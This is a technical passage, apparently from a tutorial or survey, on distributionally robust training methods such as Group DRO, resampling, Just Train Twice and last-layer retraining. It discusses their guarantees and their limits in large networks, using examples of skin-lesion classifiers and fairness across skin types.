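The developer must decide what counts as a subgroup. If the ten patients are divided by both skin tone and diagnosis, the average losses are 0.78 for dark skin with cancer, 0.33 for light skin without cancer, 0.31 for light skin with cancer and 0.30 for dark skin without cancer. Dividing by skin tone alone averages the dark-skinned patient's missed cancer with three easy healthy cases. Sagawa and colleagues therefore define subgroups by both the attribute and the label. In the earlier example of ink beside lesions, the 20 images of melanomas without ink would form a subgroup that counts as much as the 810 moles without ink.

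### The Group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which updated the network on only the worst subgroup at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running weight $\lambda_k$ for each subgroup $k$ and changes it gradually. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a batch form of this algorithm in which each round has four steps.

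1. Draw a batch of training images with their diagnoses and subgroup labels.
2. Compute the average loss $\ell_k$ of each subgroup in the batch.
3. Multiply each subgroup's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_k}$ and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_k\, e^{\eta \ell_k}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, e^{\eta \ell_j}}.$$

4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_k \lambda_k \ell_k$.

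The step size $\eta$ controls how much the weights change at each update. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and two subgroups have equal weights and losses of 0.3 and 0.9. The multipliers are $e^{0.15} = 1.16$ and $e^{0.45} = 1.57$, so the weights become 0.58 and 0.78 before rescaling and 0.43 and 0.57 after it. The network's update then uses the weighted loss $0.43 \times 0.3 + 0.57 \times 0.9 = 0.64$, compared with 0.60 under equal weights.

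The weights carry over from round to round, so small differences accumulate. If neither loss changed, the weaker subgroup's weight would reach 0.95 after ten rounds. With a step size of 1 it would take five rounds, and with a step size of 0.01 it would take 500. Pfohl and colleagues tried both of these step sizes, among others. In practice, the extra weight should lower the weaker subgroup's loss, and if it falls below the other subgroup's loss, the weights begin to move back. They settle when every subgroup that still has weight has the same loss. If training can't bring one subgroup's loss down to the level of the others, that subgroup ends up with nearly all the weight.

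Random batches contain few images from rare subgroups, which makes $\ell_k$ noisy for those subgroups. A batch of 50 images from Fitzpatrick17k, for example, would contain about two of type VI skin, so that subgroup's weight would partly follow the noise. Drawing equal numbers from each subgroup makes the estimates steadier, but reuses the same few images from the rare ones often.

For a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ rounds gives a worst-group loss that approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the remaining gap can therefore take four times as many rounds. The proof does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm worked well in their experiments and added less than 5% to the training time. It needs subgroup labels only during training, so a clinic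 can use the finished network without recording anyone's skin type.

Group DRO compares subgroups by their raw losses, so it can give the most weight to the wrong subgroup. In HAM10000, malignancy is far more common in older patients. A model that ignored the image and predicted the malignancy rate of each patient's age band would have a loss of about 0.03 for the youngest band and 0.63 for the oldest. Group DRO would then concentrate on the oldest patients, mainly because their diagnoses are less predictable. Pfohl and colleagues saw a similar effect in hospital records, where subgroups with more deaths had higher losses, and the ranking by loss had little relation to the ranking by AUC. They tried subtracting the loss due to the outcome rate alone, and also using AUC to set the weights, but neither change consistently improved on ERM.

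*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) instead compares subgroups by excess loss, which is the current loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that subgroup. If two subgroups have losses of 0.9 and 0.3 and lowest achievable losses of 0.85 and 0.05, their excess losses are 0.05 and 0.25, so the second gets the weight. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so the paper estimates it by training separate models on each subgroup and testing them on held-out patients. This would be hard for type VI skin, which has so few malignant images. Excess loss also departs from max-min fairness, because a subgroup with poor images can keep a high loss without getting more weight.

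### Resampling keeps the weights fixed

Resampling draws training examples so that every subgroup appears equally often. With $m$ subgroups, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} R_g(\theta).$$

Like Group DRO, it removes the advantage that large subgroups have under ERM, but its weights stay at $1/m$ however badly the model performs on a subgroup. The following example uses three invented networks and a training set in which 90% of the patients have light skin.

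| | Loss, light skin | Loss, dark skin | ERM objective | Resampling objective | Group DRO objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Network Y | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Network Z | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

ERM selects X, resampling selects Y and Group DRO selects Z. Moving from Y to Z lowers the loss for dark skin by 0.10 and raises it for light skin by 0.30. Group DRO selects Z despite the larger increase because it minimises the highest group loss, and the loss for dark skin is still higher than the loss for light skin. A developer who considers the increase for light skin too large has a reason to prefer resampling.

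Fixed weights could also select Z if more than 75% of the weight were on dark skin. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers. But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem, and for non-convex losses it may not exist. A simplified version of their counterexample has three possible models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) for two subgroups. Group DRO selects the third model. No fixed weighting does, because one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less.

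In their 2019 experiments, the practical difference between the methods depended on the dataset. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 64% for ERM, 88% for resampling and 91% for Group DRO. For hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), it was 48%, 83% and 89%. Resampling therefore achieved most of Group DRO's improvement over ERM on both image tasks. But on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, resampling reached only 65%, compared with 66% for ERM and 78% for Group DRO. These networks are old, and the artificial background in Waterbirds is a much cleaner cue than anything in a clinic.

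### Training without subgroup labels

Most dermoscopic images have no skin-type label, which rules out both Group DRO and resampling by skin type. CVaR DRO would still work, and so would Just Train Twice, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has two stages. In the first, a network trains by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, and the developer lists the training images that it misclassifies. In the second, a new network trains on the same data with each listed image repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. It therefore minimises a weighted sum of the losses,

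$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i,$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for the images on the list and 1 for all the others. The first stage has to be short, because a large network that trains for long enough can classify every training image correctly and leave the list empty.

The ink example shows why this can work. In the training images, melanoma makes up 47% of the inked lesions (80 of 170) and 2% of the others (20 of 830). Suppose the first network misses all 20 melanomas without ink and wrongly flags 30 of the inked moles. If each of those 50 images appears ten times in the second stage, melanoma makes up 18% of the inked images and 20% of the others, so ink is almost useless as a cue. If each appears twenty times, the figures are 11% and 33%, and the second network could learn to treat ink as a sign of a harmless mole.

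The number of repeats therefore has to suit the data, and choosing it still relies on subgroup labels. Liu and colleagues chose the number of repeats and the length of the first stage by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with subgroup labels. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. The labelled set can be small. With 119 images, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

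CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 75.9% on Waterbirds, although it too puts more weight on high-loss examples. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to how often the weighted examples change. CVaR DRO reselects the highest-loss fraction of examples at every step. The share of waterbirds on land in this fraction fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% of the error list in Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the list every ten passes, which makes Just Train Twice more like CVaR DRO, its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

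In another test, replacing each image on the list with a random one from the same subgroup lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The method seems to work mainly by getting the balance between subgroups roughly right, so the particular images matter little.

In skin datasets, unlike in Waterbirds, an image can have a high loss simply because its diagnosis label is wrong. The dermatologist who checked labels for Groh and colleagues found 3.4% of them wrong, so wrong labels may be nearly as common in Fitzpatrick17k as images of type VI skin. Both CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice would give the mislabelled images extra weight.

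Tests on patient data also show that Just Train Twice can lower worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested it on a registry of people with acute heart disease. Without subgroup labels for training or choosing settings, its worst-group accuracy was 67%, compared with 93% for ERM. With subgroup labels in the validation set, it rose to 90%, still below ERM. But on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, its worst-group accuracy without any subgroup labels was 60%, compared with 42% for ERM.

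Other methods first estimate the missing subgroup labels, for example by clustering images with similar network features, and then train as if the estimates were true labels.

### What the guarantee covers

The protection that Group DRO offers comes from one inequality. If future patients are a mixture of the training subgroups with shares $\beta_g$, then

$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

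Whatever share of patients each subgroup makes up, the average loss cannot exceed the worst subgroup's loss. If each subgroup's loss were the same as among the ten patients, Model A's average loss would be 0.47 at a clinic where 90% of patients have dark skin, and it could not exceed 0.49 at any clinic. This bound holds for any network, including one trained by ERM. Group DRO only tries to make the worst subgroup's loss as small as possible.

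The cap assumes that each $P_g$ stays the same, including the share of patients with cancer. If 80% of the dark-skinned patients at a specialist clinic had cancer, rather than the 40% in the table, Model A's average loss for them would be $0.8 \times 0.78 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.68$, which is above the cap of 0.49. If the developer had defined the subgroups by skin tone and diagnosis together, the cap would be 0.78 and would cover this clinic. Subgroups that combine the attribute with the diagnosis can represent three of the four basic shifts that Yang and colleagues describe: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

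The guarantee does not cover attribute generalisation. If no training image shows type VI skin, no mixture of the training subgroups contains any, so the inequality puts no limit on the loss for those patients. The guarantee also does not cover changes in how images look within a subgroup, such as those caused by a new camera or an earlier stage of disease. Such a change could raise the loss for every subgroup at once.

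Even when the mixture assumption holds, the cap applies only to the average loss in a subgroup. It does not limit the loss for an individual patient or guarantee sensitivity at a particular threshold. The cap also applies to the true average over all patients in the subgroup, while training can only measure the average over the available images. Large networks can fit those images almost perfectly and still do badly on new patients from the same subgroup, so Group DRO usually needs strong regularisation.

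### Extending the uncertainty set

The 2025 paper by Konti and colleagues addresses changes within a subgroup. It draws a separate Wasserstein ball around each subgroup's training data and protects against the worst distribution in each ball as well as the worst mixture of subgroups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g \sup_{P \in \mathcal P_g} \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

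where $\mathcal P_g$ is the ball around subgroup $g$. Searching every distribution in a ball is impractical for a neural network, so the algorithm alters the training examples one at a time. For each example $(x,y)$, it searches for an altered version $z$ with a high value of

$$\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y), z\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the alteration and $\gamma$ sets how much that cost counts. It then updates the subgroup weights and the network as in Group DRO, using the altered examples. With a very large $\gamma$, the examples hardly change and the method approaches ordinary Group DRO.

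On the income data, where the mix of education levels differed between training and testing, worst-group accuracy rose from 56% with Group DRO to 61%, a modest improvement given that results varied by 4 to 6 points across ten runs. For images, the main problem is the choice of $c$. A new camera may shift the colour of every pixel slightly, producing a large total change in pixel distance, while a small blot over the lesion could hide the diagnosis with a smaller change. A ball wide enough to include the new camera's images might therefore also include many that nobody could diagnose. The search is also slow. Konti and colleagues used 100 steps for each example before every update of the network, which would make training a large image classifier take roughly a hundred times as much computation.

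Gourabathina and colleagues study what happens when a subgroup is present in the training data but missing from the Group DRO objective, for example because nobody recorded the patients' age. They prove that any division of the population into two or more subgroups contains at least one whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining subgroups, so Group DRO cannot improve on it, or some optimal Group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted subgroup than ERM does.

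ERM already has the lowest possible average loss over the population. With two subgroups, if training on the known subgroup alone lowers its loss below the ERM level, the omitted subgroup's loss must rise, because otherwise the average would fall below that minimum. If the known subgroup makes up 90% of patients and its loss falls by 0.01, the loss of the omitted 10% must rise by at least 0.09. With more subgroups, the loss may rise in another known subgroup instead, which is why the theorem guarantees only that at least one such subgroup exists.

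Their own experiments suggest that this harm is not inevitable. On CheXpert, they gave the methods labels for either race or gender and measured accuracy on combinations of the two. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of about 70% with either label, compared with 42% for ERM, though its average accuracy was lower, at 81% against 89%. Group DRO probably helps because it corrects the imbalance between positive and negative X-rays, which also benefits the unrecorded subgroups. Without any subgroup labels, retraining only the final layer on equal numbers of each class gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%. Gourabathina and colleagues' new method, which makes a small correction to a trained ERM network based on the examples it classified with the least confidence, scored 75.3%.

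Some subgroups may need different decision rules, which a single classifier can struggle to combine. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2025 paper, give each subgroup its own final layer, or expert, on top of image features that all the experts share. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the loss of expert $i$ on patients from subgroup $j$. With $m$ subgroups there are $m^2$ such losses, and their method, MEDRO, minimises

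$$\sum_{i} R_{i,i} \;+\; \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum keeps each expert good at its own subgroup, and the maximum penalises the worst pairing of expert and subgroup. For example, an expert for light skin must also do tolerably well on dark skin. If a patient's subgroup is not recorded when the network is in use, the network averages the experts' outputs or uses a small extra network to weight them.

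Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set. The enlargement covers mismatches between experts and patients, but every $R_{i,j}$ is still an average over patients from one of the training subgroups, so the formal guarantee covers only mixtures of those subgroups.

On eight datasets from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, MEDRO averaged a worst-group accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 67.4% for Group DRO and 67.8% for a version of Group DRO with as many final layers as MEDRO. The methods differed little on CheXpert, where MEDRO scored 75.0%, Group DRO 74.5% and a simple fixed reweighting 75.7%. The largest difference was on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. MEDRO's accuracy there was 87.8%, compared with 68.4% for Group DRO. But ERM alone scored 70.8% when trained from scratch and 84.2% when it started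 from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so the starting network may explain much of MEDRO's lead.

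## What the robust objectives do in large neural networks

Group DRO gives more weight to whichever subgroup has the highest training loss. A large network can bring that loss close to zero in every subgroup, so the losses barely differ. New patients from one subgroup may still get less accurate diagnoses than the rest, but the training loss no longer shows this.

A low average is enough to cause this. Losses cannot be negative, so a subgroup with a share $\alpha_g$ of the training images satisfies

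$$\hat R_g(f) \le \frac{\hat R(f)}{\alpha_g}.$$

Type VI skin makes up 4.0% of Fitzpatrick17k. If ERM lowers the average training loss to 0.001, the loss on type VI is at most 0.025. Such a network is close to optimal for ERM, resampling and Group DRO. Group DRO multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_k}$, which is almost 1 when the loss is almost 0, so the weights also barely change.

The remaining difference between subgroups comes from the generalisation gap,

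$$\delta_g = R_g(f) - \hat R_g(f),$$

which is the loss on new patients from subgroup $g$ minus the loss on its training images. It tends to be larger for small subgroups. A network can fit a few dozen images one by one without picking up what the disease generally looks like on that skin.

### Ordinary and strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on the datasets Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI's 206,175 training pairs of sentences, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. They used ResNet-50, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, for the images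 and the language model BERT for the text.

They trained these networks in three ways. Ordinary training used the default settings and continued until the network fitted the training data. The second way used a strong L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared parameters that keeps them small. This penalty was 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. The third way was early stopping, in which the image networks made one pass through the data instead of 300 or 50, and BERT made three instead of 20. Each cell below gives the accuracy of ERM and then of Group DRO, in per cent.

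| Training | Dataset | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
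| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

With ordinary training, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brought no improvement in this setting, but Waterbirds is an exception. There, Group DRO was 17 points better than empirical risk minimisation on the worst test group, even though both networks classified every training image correctly.

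Once a penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, the network misclassifies some training images, and the objective determines which. ERM gives up accuracy on the rare group. Regularisation therefore lowered ERM's accuracy on that group on both image datasets, and helped only when combined with Group DRO. The fairest comparison uses the training that suited each method best. In that comparison, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% on Waterbirds, from 41.1% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 66.0% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. The type of regularisation also mattered, since a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT.

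The Waterbirds validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, which made the rare group's accuracy easy to measure when choosing the settings. Medical studies usually lack this advantage. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set. A random sample of Fitzpatrick17k would produce such a validation set.

Inexact subgroup labels did less damage. In another CelebA test, they replaced the gender label with one for whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, creating 64 groups. Robust training with these labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM.

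### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the generalisation gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses $C$ on validation data. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then keeps giving the small group more weight until its training loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.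 Setting $C$ to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected, which improved results for the small groups but made them worse for the large ones.

The size adjustment can also change which group gets the weight. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, took dermoscopic images in which bandages appeared only beside benign lesions, and added bandages to a few malignant ones. They expected Group DRO to upweight this rare group, but the group's training loss fell quickly and the weight moved to the two groups without bandages. Group DRO still raised accuracy on the rare group from ERM's 55.6% to 76.3%, because its objective already ignores group size. With the size adjustment, the weight went to the rare group and accuracy on it rose to 80.3%.

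### Why example weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen a similar result with fixed weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared.

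The logarithmic loss helps to explain why. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the network gives to the correct answer. When $m$ is large, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, so an example with weight $w$ contributes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the log-odds by $\ln 256 = 5.5$, which is a large change if typical log-odds are around 10. But a network that classifies all its training images correctly can always lower the loss further by raising the log-odds. If they reach 500, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters, and the boundary between the classes depends on where the nearest training examples lie, whatever their weights.

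Theorists had proved this for linear classifiers before Byrd and Lipton ran their experiments. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in deep networks.

The convergence can be very slow. Under the most extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. An L2 penalty also preserves some of the weights' effect, because it stops the log-odds from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that there is no principled way to choose that strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not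 preserve the weights' effect.

They also found that weights still mattered after 1,000 passes in a residual network with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. The effect vanished when they removed that step. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which may partly explain why Group DRO differed from ERM on Waterbirds after ordinary training. It cannot fully explain this, because the two methods did not differ on CelebA with the same network.

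*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training. The result covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses at each step, including Group DRO and CVaR DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Every update moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and the weights affect only how much each input contributes.

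Take a model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first has the input $(1,0,1)$ and the target 1, and the second has the input $(0,1,1)$ and the target 0. After any number of updates, the parameters equal $a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1)$ for some $a$ and $b$. To fit both targets, they must satisfy

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2b = 0,$$

so $a = 2/3$ and $b = -1/3$. Giving the first example 100 times the weight changes the path to this solution, but the solution itself stays the same. ERM reaches it too.

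For neural networks, the proof needs stronger assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and extremely wide.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely.
- The weight of every example settles at a value above zero.

With a squared loss, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and ERM's then shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. For ordinary classification without regularisation, the result covers only linear models, because the parameters grow without limit and the approximation behind the neural-network proof no longer holds.

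Zhai and colleagues also examined L2 penalties. For a squared loss, if the penalised network still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty can therefore make a large difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits. ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all ended with the same parameters when the penalty coefficient was 0.1, but not when it was 10.

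These theorems do not cover the successful runs of Sagawa and colleagues, because early stopping and strong penalties kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The image networks used in dermatology also have limited width and can change their internal features considerably during training, whereas extremely wide networks hardly change theirs. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They argue that early stopping is not a general solution, because even with it, robust methods had rarely beaten ERM on realistic datasets. If the theory is roughly right, the training images and the starting network matter more than the weights given to the images. More photographs of dark skin or a better pretrained network would then be a more dependable remedy than a new weighting rule.

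### Balancing the data

Discarding images changes the training set, so it can still have an effect when training continues to a perfect fit. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, kept every example from the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others. This left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. They compared this subsampling with resampling by group, resampling by class alone (which needs no attribute labels) and Group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

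| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Resampling by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Resampling by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Simple balancing did about as well as Group DRO except on MultiNLI. ERM also did far better than in the 2019 experiments, where even its tuned version reached only 48% on CelebA and 64% on Waterbirds. The wider search over learning rates and batch sizes probably helped, which suggests that some of Group DRO's original lead came from poor settings for the ERM baseline.

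The effect of regularisation fits the theory. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO and 12 points for resampling by group, but only 1.5 points for subsampling. Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy did more harm, lowering worst-group accuracy by at least 10 points for every method, so subgroup labels were more useful for model selection than for training.

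The misleading words in MultiNLI appear in only about 7% of its sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO won on this dataset because removing such a mild correlation isn't worth discarding most of the data, while this method can correct it more gently. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses theoretically when discarding data does help. For a linear classifier on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common, it proves that equal group sizes can lower the worst group's error.

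Subsampling to balance the groups would discard most of Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of 16,012 skin images. Six skin types and two diagnoses make 12 groups, and the smallest has about 61 images, so a balanced set would contain only about 730. A pretrained network may need only a few hundred images to separate waterbirds from landbirds, but skin diagnosis is much harder.

### Retraining only the last layer

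Subsampling the whole training set also removes images that could have helped the network learn useful features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, avoid this by balancing only the data used to retrain the last layer. They noticed that an ERM network can learn the right features and still rely on the wrong ones. Their ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds, but 93.7% on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on such images. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94% on the grey-background images.

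Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps.

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training images.
2. Remove its last layer, which turns the features into a diagnosis, and keep the rest fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each subgroup.

The new layer is an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty that reduces its reliance on irrelevant features. Training it on held-out images worked better than reusing the training images, probably because the network had already overfitted them. The method therefore needs subgroup labels only for the held-out set.

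Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's published scores on the same datasets were 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on the two image datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work in which the features from ERM were about as useful as those from Group DRO. A version that balances only the classes remained competitive in the 2026 chest X-ray tests of Gourabathina and colleagues.

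A new last layer can only use features that the network has kept. In one artificial test, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the car-or-truck feature well. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard useful features in their final layers, and that retraining on features from every layer improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

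Results on skin images are mixed. In the bandage experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages to 86.5%, the best of any method they tested. But another group then had the lowest accuracy, at 75.8%, about the same as under Group DRO. On Fitzpatrick17k, the AUC for malignancy on skin types V and VI was 0.81 both before and after retraining, while reweighting the groups during full training raised it to 0.85. The ERM network may not have learned good enough features for detecting cancer on dark skin.

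### When a subgroup's loss cannot fall

Regularisation prevents a network from memorising the training set, which gives Group DRO something to work on but exposes it to another problem. Suppose subgroup A has clear images and a loss of 0.40, which further training could lower to 0.10. In subgroup B, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and nothing in the images reveals which. Without memorising them, the best the network can do is to give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.8. Its average loss on the recorded labels is then

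$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.50.$$

If B's loss has already reached 0.50, it is still higher than A's, so Group DRO keeps increasing B's weight. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, B has 92% of the weight after 50 rounds and over 99% after 100. Subgroup A could still improve a great deal, but it has almost no influence on training.

The objective itself can also favour the wrong network. Both networks here are invented.

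| | Loss, A | Loss, B | Highest loss | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Network Q | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Group DRO selects P, because it has the lower highest loss. Q is much better for A and only slightly worse for B.

If B's loss of 0.50 comes from wrong labels, the network's loss on new patients with correct labels would be only $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, so the measured loss overstates how poorly the network serves B. If the loss comes from ambiguous lesions, it would also be 0.50 on new patients, and only better information would reduce it.

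Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, produced this failure in an experiment. They created two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, then flipped a fifth of the labels in one of the large groups. They used a linear model that could not memorise the flipped labels. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group, and its worst-group test loss was 0.35. Their own method, which favours the group whose update most reduces the average loss across all groups, had a worst-group test loss of 0.25.

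A more direct repair is to compare the groups by excess loss, as in the last columns of the table. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise its highest value:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big[ R_g(\theta) - R_g^\star \big], \qquad R_g^\star = \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta').$$

In the table, $R_A^\star$ is 0.10 and $R_B^\star$ is 0.50. The new objective selects Q, whose highest excess loss is 0.02, compared with 0.30 for P.

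Minimising the highest excess loss can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example that amounts to choosing between model A, with losses of 0.50 and 0.90 for two groups, and model B, with losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The lowest achievable losses for the groups are 0 and 0.40, although the only model that achieves 0 for the first group has a loss of 1 for the second. The highest excess loss is 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B, so the rule picks A. Compared with B, A lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 but raises the second group's by 0.50. Plain DRO picks B, the better model here, because its highest loss is 0.51, compared with 0.90 for A.

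In their 2026 paper on excess loss, Konti and colleagues point out that the best achievable loss can differ between two groups even when they come from the same population, since a model can reach a lower loss on data from a clinic that records more tests. They estimate this best loss, $R_g^\star$, with a separate model for each group. The algorithm in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) trains such models alongside the main one.

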